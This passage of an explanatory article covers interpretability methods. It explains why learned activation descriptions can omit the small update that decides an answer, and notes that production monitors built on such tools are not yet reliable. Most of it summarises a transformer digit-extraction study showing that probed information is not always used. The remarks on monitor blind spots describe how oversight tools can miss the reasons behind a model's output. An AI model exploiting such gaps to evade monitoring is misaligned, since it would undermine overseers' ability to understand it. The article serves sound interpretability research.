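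The training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful to what the model does, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training. The reconstruction goal may also favour large carried vectors over small updates that decide an answer. In the earlier example, an update of length 1 changed the answer from "Mary" to "John" in a stream of length 20. If the training measures squared error, leaving out that update could add as little as 1/400 of the stream's squared length to the error. A description could therefore allow an excellent reconstruction and still omit the reason for the answer.

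According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's activity into text, but these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Information the answer does not use

A tool can also mislead researchers even when it reads the stream correctly. Barez and colleagues warn researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) provides an unusually clear example because it uses a task with a known formula.

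They trained small transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. The input D gives the digit's position, counting from 0 at the right, and the answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For N = 314, B = 10 and D = 1, 10¹ = 10 and 314/10 = 31.4, which rounds down to 31. Dividing 31 by 10 leaves a remainder of 1, the middle digit of 314. Three separately trained 10-layer models averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases held back from training.

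The models seemed to follow the formula. At the token for D, linear probes recovered B^D from the stream with an R² of 1.00, and both N/B^D and its rounded-down value with an R² of 0.96. A linear calculation from N, B and D did much worse, with an R² of 0.25 for B^D and 0.50 for the other two. From these results alone, someone would probably conclude that the model computes the quotient at this position and passes it on to produce the answer.

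Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions actually read from the token for D. They kept the original prompt but replaced the keys and values that attention at the output positions read from D's position, taking them from another prompt. The other prompt differed in only one of the three inputs and had a different answer:

| Input that differs in the other prompt | Original answer kept | Answer changed to the other prompt's |
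|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

If the output had used the quotient from this position, changing N should have changed the answer. For example, changing N from 314 to 725 changes the quotient from 31.4 to 72.5. But the model still gave the original answer. It used information from this position only to determine which digit to report.

The output positions also got their information about D mainly in the early layers. Blocking them from reading D's position in the last six layers left accuracy at 99.75%, while blocking them in the first two lowered it to 73.08%. The quotient was easiest to read from the stream after those early layers and remained readable in later ones, where blocking those reads made almost no difference.

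The probes could already recover some of the intermediate quantities from networks with their initial random weights, in a few cases almost as well as after training, so part of what they detected was available without any training. Darade and Thorat suggest another possible reason. A transformer applies the same MLP weights at every position, so a calculation that helps at the output may also run at D's position, where nothing uses the result.

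They also searched for a small set of attention routes that could do the task. The sets they found kept about a fifth of the possible connections and still reached 93.40% accuracy on average. In these sets, N, B and D travelled to the output mostly by separate routes, and no stable step combined all three beforehand.

Darade and Thorat searched attention routes but didn't break down the calculation at the output positions, where the three inputs finally meet. The model may follow the formula there or use a different method, and they don't conclude that it never computes the quotient. The step's absence from their circuit therefore rules out only one place where the model might have combined the inputs.

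Whether unused information is a problem depends on why it is being read. A monitor that only has to detect the quotient could use the probe at D's position, as long as the probe's output stays correlated with the quotient on new inputs. Explaining or editing the model's behavior requires evidence that the model uses what the probe finds. Changing the quotient at D's position would probably not correct wrong answers, because replacing everything the output read there with values from a different N changed none of the answers.
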